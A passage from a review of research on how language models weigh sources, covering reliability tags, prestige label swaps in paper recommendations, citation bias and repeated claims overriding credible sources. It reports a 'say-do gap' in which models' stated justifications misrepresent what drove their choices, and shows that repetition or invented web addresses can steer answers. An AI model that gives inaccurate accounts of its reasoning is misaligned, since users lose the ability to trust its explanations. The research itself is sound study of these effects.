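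The model may, however, have learned only to discount the unreliable tag, not to favour the reliable one. In the second stage, the researchers gave some aliases a third tag that was new to the model, and it named the people behind them more accurately than the people behind aliases with the reliable tag. The researchers had no explanation for this, although the model was more accurate with the reliable tag than with the new one when they merged the two stages.

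For citations, it also matters whether the model can still connect a claim with its source after training. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict which tag a definition had carried, using the model's internal activity while it answered a question. The classifier failed when the tag came at the start of the definition, as in the main experiment, but succeeded when the alias came before the tag. The failure is only modest evidence that the information is missing, but it suggests that a model can learn less from an unreliable source without keeping a usable record of where a claim came from. The model would then have no basis for naming a source that had influenced its answer.

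*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) used sources with ordinary names and a much larger model, the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The researchers invented 60 chatbots and two news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which gave conflicting descriptions of every chatbot. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also contained descriptions without a source, each matching one of the two outlets. An outlet's reliability was the share of these descriptions that it matched. The researchers then asked the model to describe the other 20 chatbots, for which it had seen only the conflicting reports.

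The model gave the TechNews description for 98% of the test chatbots when TechNews was 100% reliable, for all of them at 90% reliability, for 92% at 75%, and for 60% at 50%, where neither outlet was more reliable. Both outlets had described all the chatbots, so counting names or claims could not have produced this pattern. However, the percentages are a poor measure of how strong the preference was, because a model that assigned TechNews a 75% chance of being right and always gave the more likely answer would agree with TechNews every time.

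In the experiment, the model only had to repeat a description. When Berglund and colleagues tried to get models to behave like the chatbot in the more reliable description, their early results were inconclusive.

### Web addresses as markers

Like a website's address, the tags and outlet names in these experiments show where a text comes from. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested how such a marker affects how much a model stores. They trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people that included details such as birth date, university and employer. One eighth of the training text described people whose details appeared 100 times each. The rest was filler about people from a pool of 100 million, most of whom never appeared and very few of whom appeared twice.

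The filler reduced how much the models stored about the recurring people by a factor of up to 20. When the researchers put a special token in front of each biography of a recurring person, the reduction was only a factor of two. With 300 appearances per person instead of 100, the token eliminated the reduction. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to the words "wikipedia.org" at the start of every Wikipedia paragraph, and conclude that models can detect by themselves which domains are rich in high-quality knowledge.

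The label "high-quality" is misleading, because the same procedure generated the filler and the useful biographies, and neither was truer than the other. The filler did harm because its facts almost never recurred. When the researchers replaced it with constantly varied biographies of only 1,000 people, it did no harm. The models had therefore learned that the marker came before facts that would appear again, so it indicated a form of exposure. A marker on a widely copied rumour could have the same effect.

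*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) later applied the idea to real web pages. The researchers put the website's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document for the first 90% of training, then left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests. An ordinary model averaged 55.7% with the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. Models with 600 million, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters also improved, though the researchers did only one training run for each setting.

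It is unclear whether the model gained by learning which sites were good. When Gao and colleagues replaced every address with a meaningless string, the average score was still 56.7%, and short descriptions of each document's topic worked about as well. The model seems to have benefited from knowing which documents belonged together. The researchers suggest that it may have learned more from useful sites, or may only have organised the material better regardless of quality, but their data don't show which.

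They also found that a model trained with addresses associates the names of sites with certain kinds of answers. On a test of everyday knowledge, their model scored 54.7% without an address, 60.9% when the question followed the address of a trivia site, factmonster.com, and 53.6% when it followed that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive content. An invented address, factquizmaster.com, also raised the score by about six points. Since that site doesn't exist, the model must have responded to the words in its name. Invented addresses chosen to suit each test made almost no difference to the ordinary model's scores.

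These results extend the work on source markers from artificial data to the kind of text developers use. But none of the ten tests included sources that disagreed, so they don't show whether a model trained this way would give the better site's claim when two sites conflict.

### Correct and false answers in equal numbers

Most training text has no dependable sign of how reliable it is, and it mixes correct and false claims. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) asks whether training still favours the correct claims. The main experiments used 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a solution containing an error. Both solutions had the same format, and neither had a stated source.

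Researchers usually test whether a model favors the truth by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the correct answer and to one false answer. Krestnikov argues that this comparison is biased. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 102, and the errors are 92, 96, 108 and 112. Half of the training text gives the correct answer, and the other half is split equally among the four errors. A model that copies these frequencies assigns 0.5 to the correct answer and 0.5 / 4 = 0.125 to each false one. It ranks the correct answer above each individual error, so it appears to favor the truth even though it has only reproduced the proportions in its data.

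To correct for this, Krestnikov adds up all the possible errors:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(false) over all possible errors)

In the example, the share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 4 × 0.125) = 0.5. A model that copies frequencies therefore scores 50% however many forms the errors take, so only a higher score indicates a preference for the correct answer.

The correction removes most of the apparent preference. For a model with 86 million parameters, the pairwise comparison favoured the correct answer in 87.4% of cases. By probability, the correct answer had 77.6% against the one error in the training text and 59.0% against all possible errors. A second set of problems gave 59.4%. This leaves a real but modest preference of about nine percentage points. Larger models, with up to 3.08 billion parameters, scored between 54.5% and 56.8% on new problems.

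Models with 3.5 to 26 million parameters scored below 50% on the main set of problems. This is partly because very small models assign probability to answers that never occurred in their training, which makes the measure underestimate them.

These results apply to random errors, which differ unpredictably from one problem to the next. Krestnikov also trained models on coherent errors, where a single false rule produced the wrong answer to every problem of a given type. The preference for the correct answer disappeared. Scores ranged from 43.5% to 48.8% in the main experiments and were closer to 50% when the correct and false answers had the same length. In the larger models, they ranged from 49.3% to 50.7%. The preference also disappeared when a fixed scheme swapped names throughout Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo".

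When the false answers followed a coherent rule, the models preferred the more frequent answer. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the models preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, they preferred it in 90%. The pairwise comparison is fair here because the rule allows only one false answer to each problem.

The one exception was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a problem, which left the correct answer with a share of 55.6%. Krestnikov has no explanation for this. In an earlier version of the paper, Krestnikov argued that models prefer true answers because they are easier to compress, meaning that a shorter description can generate them. Krestnikov has withdrawn that argument because two experiments designed to support it raised the pairwise scores but not the corrected share.

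The bias in the pairwise comparison could also help models answer many questions correctly, merely because people who are wrong tend to be wrong in different ways. If a hundred web pages put climate sensitivity at about 3 °C and another hundred give figures scattered between 0.5 and 12 °C, 3 °C is by far the most frequent answer, and a model that only counts will usually give it. If the other hundred pages all give 1 °C, the counts tie, and a few more pages on either side decide the answer. A campaign that repeats one false figure removes the advantage that the correct answer gets from scattered errors.

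### From small experiments to deployed chatbots

The controlled experiments show that certain effects can occur, but they are much weaker evidence of how often those effects occur in commercial products. Krestnikov makes no claims about production models. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call their datasets toys. They found that the effect of the tags grew with model size but weakened when training used larger batches of text, so we can't predict from their results what would happen at full scale.

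Real sources are also much less consistent and less clearly labeled than tags. A newspaper may be reliable on elections but not on medicine. If a web page's text doesn't name its publisher, the model can't connect the page to a reputation unless the developers add the address, as Gao and colleagues did. Without the address, the model may respond to other cues. Krestnikov reports that Li and others (2024) found that models given conflicting information follow the more formal and polished text. Companies also train their models further on selected answers and human ratings, a stage that none of these experiments included.

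Released models seem to distinguish good sources from bad ones, wherever they learned it. *The SMeL Test* (2025) reports that models were fairly good at resolving contradictions between sources of different quality. They did much worse when told to ignore untrustworthy sources and to answer "I don't know" if no reliable source was left. Every model had an error rate above 35%, and most repeated the untrustworthy information almost every time. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) reports that simply repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse a model's preference for the more credible one. A model may have learned something about reliability and still fail to use it when it answers.

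### Agreement with other text

In the experiments with tags and news outlets, a source was reliable if other training text agreed with it. The models had no access to Cleopatra or to the chatbots, only to more text about them. One can write the quantity they could learn as

learned reliability of a source = claims that other text confirms / claims that other text addresses.

A site that makes 20 claims about the climate, 18 of which match the rest of the training text, would score 0.9. This score differs from exposure, because a site that rarely appears in the training data can score as high as a famous one. It also differs from the quality of the evidence, because it does not depend on why the other texts agree. They may rest on independent measurements, or they may be five hundred blog posts that reword one false claim. Those posts would survive the removal of duplicates and raise the score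 of the lobby group that started the claim. Krasheninnikov and colleagues mention a similar danger, that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could supply this kind of support.

In an established science, most text agrees with the best evidence, so a model that follows agreement will usually cite sound sources. Agreement becomes a poor guide when a careful study contradicts an accepted result. The study might still prevail if its source has a strong record on other questions, since the reliable tag in the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues made the model more likely to accept even wrong definitions. But the source would have built that record by agreeing with most other text, and a new research group has no such record.

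## Choosing between papers when the text or the name is held fixed

When a model names papers from memory, researchers can only guess which papers it was choosing from. If they instead put a list of papers in the prompt and ask the model to choose from it, they know the options and can change one property of a paper at a time. In a label swap, they keep a paper's text fixed and change its source label, such as its authors or journal. They can also make the labels uninformative to see which papers the model chooses based on the text alone.

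### What each part of a label is worth

Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, applied label swaps to computer-science papers. They borrowed the idea from studies of hiring discrimination, in which researchers send employers matching applications under different names. Each paper came with a title, an abstract and five signals of prestige: the rank of its journal or conference (the venue), the standing of its authors' institutions, its citation count, and the highest and median h-index among its authors. An author with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.

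To find out which signals matter most, they began with a pilot of 15,000 runs on three small open models. The prompts listed ten papers with the same title and abstract but different metadata, so the model had only the metadata and the order of the list to go on. From the results, they estimated how each signal changed the odds of a recommendation:

log-odds = constant + 0.216 × venue + 0.164 × median h-index + 0.099 × highest h-index + 0.091 × citations − 0.026 × institution

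Each signal is measured in standard deviations. A venue one standard deviation more prestigious multiplies the odds of a recommendation by e^0.216, or about 1.24. That would raise a paper's chance of being recommended from 7.3%, the average in the pilot, to about 8.9%.

The researchers combined these coefficients with a second measure of importance to give each signal a weight. Venue received 0.35, median h-index 0.29, highest h-index 0.19, citations 0.14 and institution 0.03. The weights sum to one, so they rank the signals without showing how much prestige matters overall. Prestige mattered little in the pilot, where the five signals together scored 0.033 on a scale from 0 (no help in predicting the recommendation) to 1 (perfect prediction). Since the texts were identical, something else must have decided most of the choices, perhaps chance or a paper's position in the list.

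### Swapped and inflated labels

The main experiment used 250 questions, each with ten different papers: three from the top tier, three from the middle, two from the bottom and two recent ones. Eight models had to recommend the best paper for each question. They chose from the list with its original labels, from a "flipped" list in which high-tier and low-tier papers had exchanged labels, and from a "boosted" list in which mid-tier papers had inflated labels. The papers appeared in the same order in all three lists.

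One question was about techniques for analysing product reviews with conflicting opinions. Jinadu and colleagues print the labels of three of its candidates, along with each one's authority score, which is the weighted sum of the five signals.

| Text | Original label | Changed label | Authority score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: further training of BERT, a language model, for sentiment analysis | NAACL, a leading conference; 767 citations; highest h-index 167 | Flipped: a minor engineering outlet; 60 citations; h-index 7 | 0.912 → 0.157 |
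| B: another use of BERT for sentiment analysis | The minor outlet; 60 citations; h-index 7 | Flipped: NAACL; 767 citations; h-index 167 | 0.157 → 0.912 |
| C: sentiment analysis with large language models | EMNLP, another leading conference; 22 citations; h-index 4 | Boosted: EMNLP; 110 citations; h-index 77 | 0.373 → 0.737 |

Suppose a model recommends A from the original list. In the flipped list, B has A's conference, citations and author profile. The model will still recommend A if its choice depends on the text, but it will switch to B if its choice depends on the label.

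The next table shows how often the recommendation changed, averaged over three versions of the instructions.

| Model | Changed in the flipped list | Changed in the boosted list |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.4% | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.8% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.9% | 15.5% |
| Gemma 2 | 33.2% | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8 billion parameters) | 41.9% | 35.4% |
| Mistral | 49.7% | 22.0% |
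| Qwen 2.5 | 51.6% | 28.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 63.2% | 35.2% |
| All eight | 39.2% | 21.7% |

Some of these changes may be random, although Jinadu and colleagues attribute all of them to the labels. They ran the models at default settings, where the same prompt can produce different answers, and they don't report repeated runs that would measure how often this happens. The boosted lists give a rough upper limit, because random variation affects both conditions. For GPT-5.4, chance can explain at most about 12 of the 22 percentage points, so the swap probably changed at least 10% of recommendations. The same subtraction gives at least 13% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 11% for Gemini 3 Flash and 28% for Llama 3.1.

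Labels also affected which tier the models chose from. With their real labels, the three top-tier papers received 52.1% of recommendations, or about 17% each, and the two low-tier papers received 11.8%, or about 6% each. In the flipped lists, the top-tier texts received about 11% each and the low-tier texts about 10% each. These nearly equal shares suggest that text and label had similar influence on average. The label may have had more influence, because one top-tier paper probably kept its label, as there were only two low-tier papers to swap with. Some of the text's influence may come from fame, since a model can recognise a well-known paper by its title.

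Jinadu and colleagues call this pattern a dose-response relationship, although they did not raise a paper's prestige in steps. Only 40.9% of the changed recommendations in the flipped lists went to a paper with a higher authority score, which fits the pattern less well. The researchers suggest that the swap scattered the models' choices across the list.

In the boosted lists, 68.2% of the changes went to a paper with a higher score, but the boost helped the boosted papers little. They received 27.1% of recommendations, compared with 25.6% by chance (a figure that implies two or three boosted papers per list). The three commercial models chose them slightly less often than chance. The boost could still have helped, because mid-tier papers had done worse than chance before it, but their share across all eight models rose only from 20.8% to 22.8%.

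### Telling a model to ignore prestige

The three versions of the instructions tested whether a user can prevent the effect. The neutral prompt asked for the paper that best addressed the question. The mild one added that the model should not consider fame, institutions, h-indices or citation counts. The strong one told it to ignore all prestige signals, including venues, and judge only the abstract. Recommendations changed in 44.2% of the flipped lists under the neutral prompt, 41.9% under the mild one and 31.4% under the strong one, but the rate hardly differed between prompts in the boosted lists.

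The mild prompt may have failed partly because it did not mention venues, the signal with the largest weight in the pilot. It even raised the rate for the three commercial models, by 2.4 to 4.8 percentage points, though the increase is statistically significant only for the three together.

The models' explanations changed far more than their choices. The models mentioned authority in 31.6% of their justifications under the neutral prompt and 7.6% under the strong one. Jinadu and colleagues call this a "say-do gap". Some of the gap comes directly from the wording of the two debiasing prompts, which also told the models to justify their choices by technical merit or content alone. Even so, a model's explanation is poor evidence of why it chose a paper. GPT-5.4 mentioned authority in only 8.3% of its justifications, yet 22.4% of its recommendations changed when the labels did.

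### Names that carry no information

Unlike a conference's name, which may indicate a paper's quality, the gender of its authors does not, so a model that responds to gender cannot be weighing evidence. In *Who Gets Cited?* (2026), Jiangen He gave four models the titles and abstracts of 660 articles from 22 fields. Each article came with a list of 20, 30 or 48 works that it really cited, and the models usually had to select the ten most relevant. He replaced each work's real authors with invented names that were either all clearly male or all clearly female.

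Each list came in several versions, so that every work appeared under both kinds of name. With 20 works, five of them under female names, there were four versions, and each work had female names in one and male names in three. The study measures bias as

(male selection rate − female selection rate) / (male selection rate + female selection rate).

GPT-4o scored 0.042 in He's comparison of male names in the minority with female names in the minority, so it selected works about 9% more often under male names (1.042 / 0.958 ≈ 1.09). It still favoured male names by about 4% in lists where female names were the majority. Claude Sonnet favoured whichever gender was more common in the list, also by about 4%, and Claude Haiku showed a similar pattern.

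No model had a significant preference for either gender in lists with equal numbers of male and female names. This makes GPT-4o's result harder to explain as a simple preference for male names, which should have appeared in those lists too. In the Claude models, the same female names helped in some lists and hurt in others, so the effect depended more on the make-up of the list than on any fixed association between gender and quality.

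The differences are small and these models are at least two years old, but the results still show that an uninformative label can affect a citation. Prompting GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet not to prefer male authors or the majority group made little difference. The obvious remedy, as He notes, is to remove the names, but users sometimes need them.

### When prestige is a reasonable cue

Jinadu and colleagues count a response to prestige as bias because the user asked for the most relevant paper and the model does not disclose that it used any other criterion. They make an exception for users who ask for well-known work. A model that changes its recommendation when only the label changes is not tracking the content, but it may still be acting reasonably, because an abstract leaves out much of what a reader needs to judge a paper. The abstract of a study on climate sensitivity, for example, gives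 the estimate but rarely enough detail to judge the method, while reviewers at a good journal have read the whole paper. Neither a model nor a human reader could be expected to know that the label in a swap is false.

A journal's name should count for less as a reader checks more of the evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of the papers in one journal and 40% of those in another are sound, and that their abstracts look alike. A reader who has only the abstracts should prefer the first journal. Now suppose the reader checks one full paper from each and finds the same flaw in both, a flaw ten times as common in unsound papers as in sound ones. This divides the odds that each paper is sound by ten, so the probability falls from 60% to 13% for the first paper and from 40% to 6% for the second. The difference between the journals shrinks from 20 percentage points to 7.

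By this standard, the models' behaviour is partly defensible. Venue had the largest weight in the pilot, and a venue's reviewers have at least assessed the paper itself. The institution's name had almost no weight, and it shows only where the authors work. But the models had to find the paper that best addressed a question, and an abstract usually shows what a paper is about, so the label should have added little. Relying on the label is also harder to defend when a model can read the full paper. Jinadu and colleagues tested only titles and abstracts, and acknowledge that the full text might reduce the effect.

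Even when a model's use of prestige is reasonable, it can mislead a user who doesn't know about it. If someone trusts a paper because of its journal and then treats the model's recommendation as a separate judgment of the evidence, they may be counting the journal's reputation twice.

### Thirty papers without informative labels

If prestige alone guided the models, they should have no consistent favourites among papers whose prestige is hidden. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers collected 120 real papers, each with between 50 and 500 citations, on knowledge distillation, a technique for training a small model to imitate a larger one. They kept the titles and abstracts, but invented the author's surname, assigned a random year and hid the venue and citation count.

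For each of 120 prompts, a model received 30 of the papers, drawn at random, and wrote a short review or position piece that could cite at most ten of them. The limit forced the models to choose. In trials without the limit, they cited 22 to 27 of the 30 and showed no measurable preference.

Even random choices would favour some papers by luck. The researchers therefore compared each model with indifferent selection, a simulation that cites the same number of papers from the same lists at random. If it cites ten of the 30, each paper on the list has a one-in-three chance. A paper is on the list for a quarter of the prompts, so the chance that any given prompt leads to a citation of it is 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12. The chance that none of the 120 prompts does is

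(11/12)^120 ≈ 0.00003.

Indifferent selection should therefore leave practically no paper uncited, but the models left between 2 and 20 of the 120 uncited. They also concentrated their citations more, giving their twelve most-cited papers (the top 10%) between 23.3% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 30.2% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) of the total. Under indifferent selection, the twelve most-cited papers received 15.6%.

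The models largely agreed on which papers to favour. For each model, Alemohammad and colleagues calculated how much more or less often than chance it cited each paper. These preferences had an average correlation of 0.65 between models, and models from different companies agreed almost as closely as models from the same company. Asking ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to choose from the same list therefore doesn't give three independent opinions. Combining models spread citations more evenly, but the best mixture still had about 55% of the average model's excess concentration compared with choosing without preference.

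Eight researchers familiar with the field selected papers for 53 of the prompts, from the same lists and with the same limit of ten. The models had also written texts, so Alemohammad and colleagues ran them again on these prompts without asking for any text.

| Selector, on the same 53 prompts | Citations to the top 10% of papers | Papers never cited |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent selection | 18.7% | 1.6 on average |
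| Experts | 18.9% | 2 |
| Models writing a text | 24.5–31.9% | 8–26 |
| Models only selecting papers | 22.9–34.5% | 6–53 |

The baseline is higher than it is for the full set of 120 prompts because luck matters more in a smaller sample. The experts were almost exactly at the baseline, and every model was well above it in both versions of the task.

### Removing the other causes

Search rank can't explain the models' choices because the lists were random, and prestige can't because the metadata were hidden. The researchers also discarded the few fabricated references. But a model might have memorised the wording of the abstracts, or responded to the invented names or the order of the list. Alemohammad and colleagues removed these possible causes one at a time, mainly with GPT-5 mini.

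The researchers first tested the effect of wording by having each of the eleven models rewrite all 120 titles and abstracts. Four of the rewritten sets met their standards for changing the wording while keeping the meaning. GPT-5 mini's preferences among the papers in these four sets correlated at 0.96 or higher with its original preferences, after a correction for random variation.

In the next experiment, the researchers moved every title and abstract to a different paper's entry. Each entry kept its own surname, year and places in the lists. About 96% of the preference moved with the text.

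They then redrew the other features. Of the variation in GPT-5 mini's preferences, 89.4% came from the text, 5.3% from the invented surname and year, 1.5% from the order of the list and 0.3% from the other papers on it. The task and random variation between runs explained the rest. Most of the 5.3% came from the surname, so an uninformative label influenced citations here too. The effect was about half as large in GPT-4.1 mini.

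Running the same prompts again hardly changed GPT-5 mini's overall preferences, but two runs of a single prompt typically shared only about seven of their ten citations. Chance may therefore also explain a substantial share of the changed recommendations in the label-swap experiment, although that experiment used a different task and different models.

### Shared judgement or shared bias

The models therefore share a preference for certain content. To find out what kind, Alemohammad and colleagues built an index that compares how often an abstract uses terms from the core method, such as "teacher" and "student", and terms from applications, such as "speech" and "medical". The index correlated at 0.54 with the models' average preference and at 0.26 with the experts'. The models favoured papers on the method itself and neglected applied work.

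This agreement could mean that the models recognise the same good papers, or that they share a bias. The comparison with experts makes a shared bias more likely. If the abstracts had shown that some papers were clearly better, the experts should have repeatedly chosen those papers too. Instead, their lists had about three papers in common with a model's list, which is what chance would produce. Alemohammad and colleagues estimate that if the experts had a preference the study didn't detect, it was at most about 7.5% as strong as the average model's.

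This is still modest evidence, because one person completed 41 of the 53 prompts. The experts' choices also showed no stable preference between the two halves of the prompts, so they don't give a quality ranking that could prove the models wrong. An expert who thought almost any ten of the 30 papers would do might have chosen nearly at random. Since the prompts gave the topic as "knowledge distillation or model compression in deep learning", it is also sensible to prefer papers on the core method when choosing references for a short review.

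Training exposure could also explain the agreement. These papers were public before the models were trained, and a model may recognise a paper even when it is paraphrased. Alemohammad and colleagues leave open whether the models learned researchers' citation habits or developed similar judgements of what makes a paper citable.

In a later experiment, they had eight of the models choose from lists that mixed the real papers with texts written by models in earlier rounds. The correlation between the models' preferences was 0.68 for the real papers and 0.20 for the generated texts. If the models were judging the same generated texts, the drop suggests that their agreement depends partly on something they learned about the real papers in training. But the generated texts were all reviews and position pieces, which may differ less from one another in the features the models respond to. A more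 direct test would compare the models' preferences with the papers' real citation counts and with an independent assessment of the papers' methods.

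## Choosing between publishers when sources disagree

Web pages often contradict one another, unlike the papers in the experiments above, which only competed for a recommendation. If a search returns one page that links the sweetener aspartame to cancer and another that denies the link, the model has to pick an answer or report the dispute. It could decide based on the arguments on the pages, the publishers, or the number of pages that agree.

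### Relevance and the look of evidence

In an early experiment, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) built ConflictingQA, a collection of yes-or-no questions on which real web pages disagree, such as "Are electric cars really green?" They had GPT-4 write the questions, searched Google for pages on both sides, and kept the passage from each page that best matched the question. They did not include the publisher, web address or publication date.

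Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude Instant, then answered each question from two passages, one supporting yes and one supporting no. A passage's win rate is the share of its pairings in which the model gave the answer it supported. For example, a passage paired with six opposing passages in both orders has twelve pairings, so nine wins would give it a win rate of 75%. Readability made no difference, but passages closer in meaning to the question won much more often in every model except GPT-4.

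Wan and colleagues then edited the passages that supported answering yes, to see which changes would raise the win rate. For some edits, Claude Instant changed the style by adding scientific references or making the text more objective, technical or confident. Other edits increased the relevance, for example by adding keywords from the question or opening with a statement that the text was about the question. A control edit only added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Compared with the control, the relevance edits raised win rates substantially, while the style edits mostly had no effect or lowered them.

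Wan and colleagues conclude that models rely too heavily on relevance and largely ignore features that people find important, such as references and a neutral tone. The evidence for the first point is good, since the opening line raised win rates without adding any information about the answer. The second point is a weaker criticism of the models, because the added references probably gave the claims no real support. Claude Instant had to add them without changing the content and received no sources to cite, so a careful reader should ignore them too. The researchers also did not grade the evidence in the passages, so the experiment can't show whether a model would prefer a large trial to an anecdote.

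Developers have since replaced all five models, and nobody seems to have repeated the edits on current ones. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, tested newer models on a similar dataset, but varied the number and order of the passages, not their style. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) comes closer, because it compares how seven models handled true and false claims with and without a citation. A fabricated citation made every model more likely to deny a true claim, by 3 to 22 percentage points. With false claims, citations reduced the errors of the Llama, Claude and GPT models but increased those of the Gemma models and Phi-4. Real citations also increased errors overall, so reasonable distrust of citations that look invented may not fully explain the results. The prestige of the cited venue made no difference, unlike in the label swaps with papers.

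### Preferences for named publishers

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, put the publishers' names back. They gave twelve models from six companies two news stories with the same meaning, attributed each story to a different outlet, and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. They controlled for the order of the stories and paired every outlet with every other. An outlet's score is

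preference = comparisons the outlet won / comparisons the outlet took part in.

A model that judged only the content would give every outlet about 50%. The researchers used the same method for online shops and, with reworded real abstracts, for scientific journals and conferences. They also asked the models directly which of two sources was better.

The larger models had clear preferences, which were strongest for news outlets, while the smallest models were nearly indifferent. Models with strong preferences also ranked the sources similarly. Khan and colleagues suggest that these models agree because their training data share web text. This can't be the whole explanation, because two models built on the same Llama base had markedly different preferences after different further training.

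The models' preferences depended on the subject. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of comparisons when the papers were about health and in 19% when they were about computer vision. They chose Best Buy, an electronics retailer, in 97% of comparisons for electronics and 51% for groceries. This looks more like knowledge of what each source is good at than a simple preference for famous names. There were exceptions, such as models ranking *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, above a machine translation conference for papers on computational linguistics.

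Some preferences depended on how the label was worded. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons when the label gave the service's name, but in only 53% when it gave the service's handle on X, probably because the model didn't recognise the handle. Models also treated "established in" a given year differently from the equivalent age in years. They more consistently favoured journals with a higher h5-index, a measure based on recent citations.

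The stories in these comparisons had the same content, so the outlet's reputation was a reasonable tie-breaker. Khan and colleagues therefore also used real articles on 3,855 news events, with one article per event from each of a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. The models chose one of the three articles with the outlets' names hidden, shown or swapped. Showing or swapping the names noticeably changed the choices. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, even when those outlets' names were attached to articles from right-leaning ones.

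An instruction not to favour any news source had little effect on this, and sometimes strengthened the preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets. Telling the model what to look for worked better. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest offer from Amazon sellers 48.4% of the time without an instruction to prioritise price, and 70% of the time with one. It may be easier for a model to apply a stated criterion than to stop using an unstated one. Users who want a model to judge evidence might therefore get better results by naming the features they care about, such as sample size, than by asking it to be unbiased. Khan and colleagues did not test this with scientific sources.

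The researchers tested one simple version of the exposure explanation. In ten public training datasets, they counted how often each outlet's name appeared with the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News had a high count but ranked low in the models' preferences, while CNN and the BBC had low counts and ranked high. This is evidence against the idea that models favour the outlets that appear most often alongside mentions of journalistic standards. It doesn't rule out a role for exposure, because the researchers counted only one phrase and the datasets may differ from those used to train the tested models. The counts also don't distinguish praise from criticism.

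### The same facts from different kinds of source

Real outlets differ in fame, political leaning and subject, and models may have already learned the facts those outlets report. Schuster and colleagues avoided these complications by inventing both the sources and the facts. They took 373 fictional people, places, products and other entities and changed one detail at a time, which gave 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions. In one pair, the two tables gave different birth dates for a woman called Sarah Kim, 14 August 1987 and 15 October 1986, and were otherwise identical.

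Thirteen open models from four families answered a question about the disputed detail, first without any sources and then with an invented source above each table. The sources were government agencies, newspapers, named individuals or social media users. For a table A, the researchers calculated

source preference = P(A's answer, with sources) − P(A's answer, without sources).

Subtracting the second probability removes any preference for the detail itself. Without sources, the models chose the altered value 48.7% to 53.6% of the time, so the invented details were also about equally plausible.

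Many models strongly favoured either the first or the second table, regardless of its contents. Schuster and colleagues therefore presented every conflict in both orders to separate preferences about position from preferences about source. To check whether the letters A and B affected the results, they repeated the experiment with the numbers 1 and 2. Twelve of the 13 models ranked the sources in the same order.

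Overall, the models ranked governments first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both governments and newspapers to either individuals or social media users. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers. The preference for larger circulations disappeared when the researchers presented the same numbers as article IDs, so the models were responding to popularity, not just to large numbers. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects.

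Part of the government's lead may come from expertise. Schuster and colleagues matched the agencies to the subject, so Sarah Kim's birth date came from a civil registry, where a person would look it up. The newspapers had general names. The ranking may therefore mean that models favor the office that keeps the record. That preference would not necessarily extend to a government's claims on subjects such as its own economic policy.

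### Repetition overturns the ranking

In the next experiment, a government agency disagreed with social media users, who now had more support. The researchers added this support in three ways and measured how much each changed the models' answers, averaged over all 13 models.

| Support for the social media claim | Sources | Copies of the table | Average shift, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
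| One user, whose table appears twice | 1 | 2 | 30.0 |
| Two users, each with their own table | 2 | 2 | 33.9 |
| Two users named above a single table | 2 | 1 | 6.2 |

Every model favoured the social media claim when its table appeared twice, even if both copies came from the same user. When the table appeared once but was attributed to two users, the models still favoured the government's claim. Repeating the table from the same user had about five times the effect of attributing a single copy to a second user. Repetition also reversed the models' preference for claims with a named source over claims without one.

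The case of Sarah Kim illustrates the effect, based on the averages for Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model. The registry gives 1987 and a social media user gives 1986. Suppose the model assigns each date a probability of 50% before it sees the sources.

| What the prompt contains | Probability of the registry's date | Probability of the user's date |
|---|---|---|
| Both tables, without sources | 50.0% | 50.0% |
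| The registry's table and the user's table | 53.4% | 46.6% |
| The registry's table and the same user's table twice | 20.2% | 79.8% |

The registry's name adds 3.4 points, and the second copy of the user's table subtracts 33.2. The second copy adds no new information about the birth date, but it shifts the model from a slight preference for the registry to a strong preference for the user.

Schuster and colleagues tried telling the models to assess the credibility of the sources and disregard simple repetition. This weakened the effect, but in most cases not enough to restore the original ranking. They then trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B to give the same answers with repetition as the original gave without it. The training minimised

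loss = 0.2 × D(original without repetition, copy without repetition) + 0.8 × D(original without repetition, copy with repetition),

where D measures how much two models' answer probabilities differ. The first term preserves the original preferences, and the second penalises the copy for changing its answer when a table appears twice.

The training and a prompt to consider credibility together reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%, from 45.9 to 9.55 points in conflicts between a government source and an unattributed claim. The preference for the government source fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points, so the model kept about 72.5% of it. In conflicts like Sarah Kim's, the preference for the government source rose from 3.4 to 9.1 points and the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points. The registry's date would then have a probability of 59.1% without repetition and 51.9% with it.

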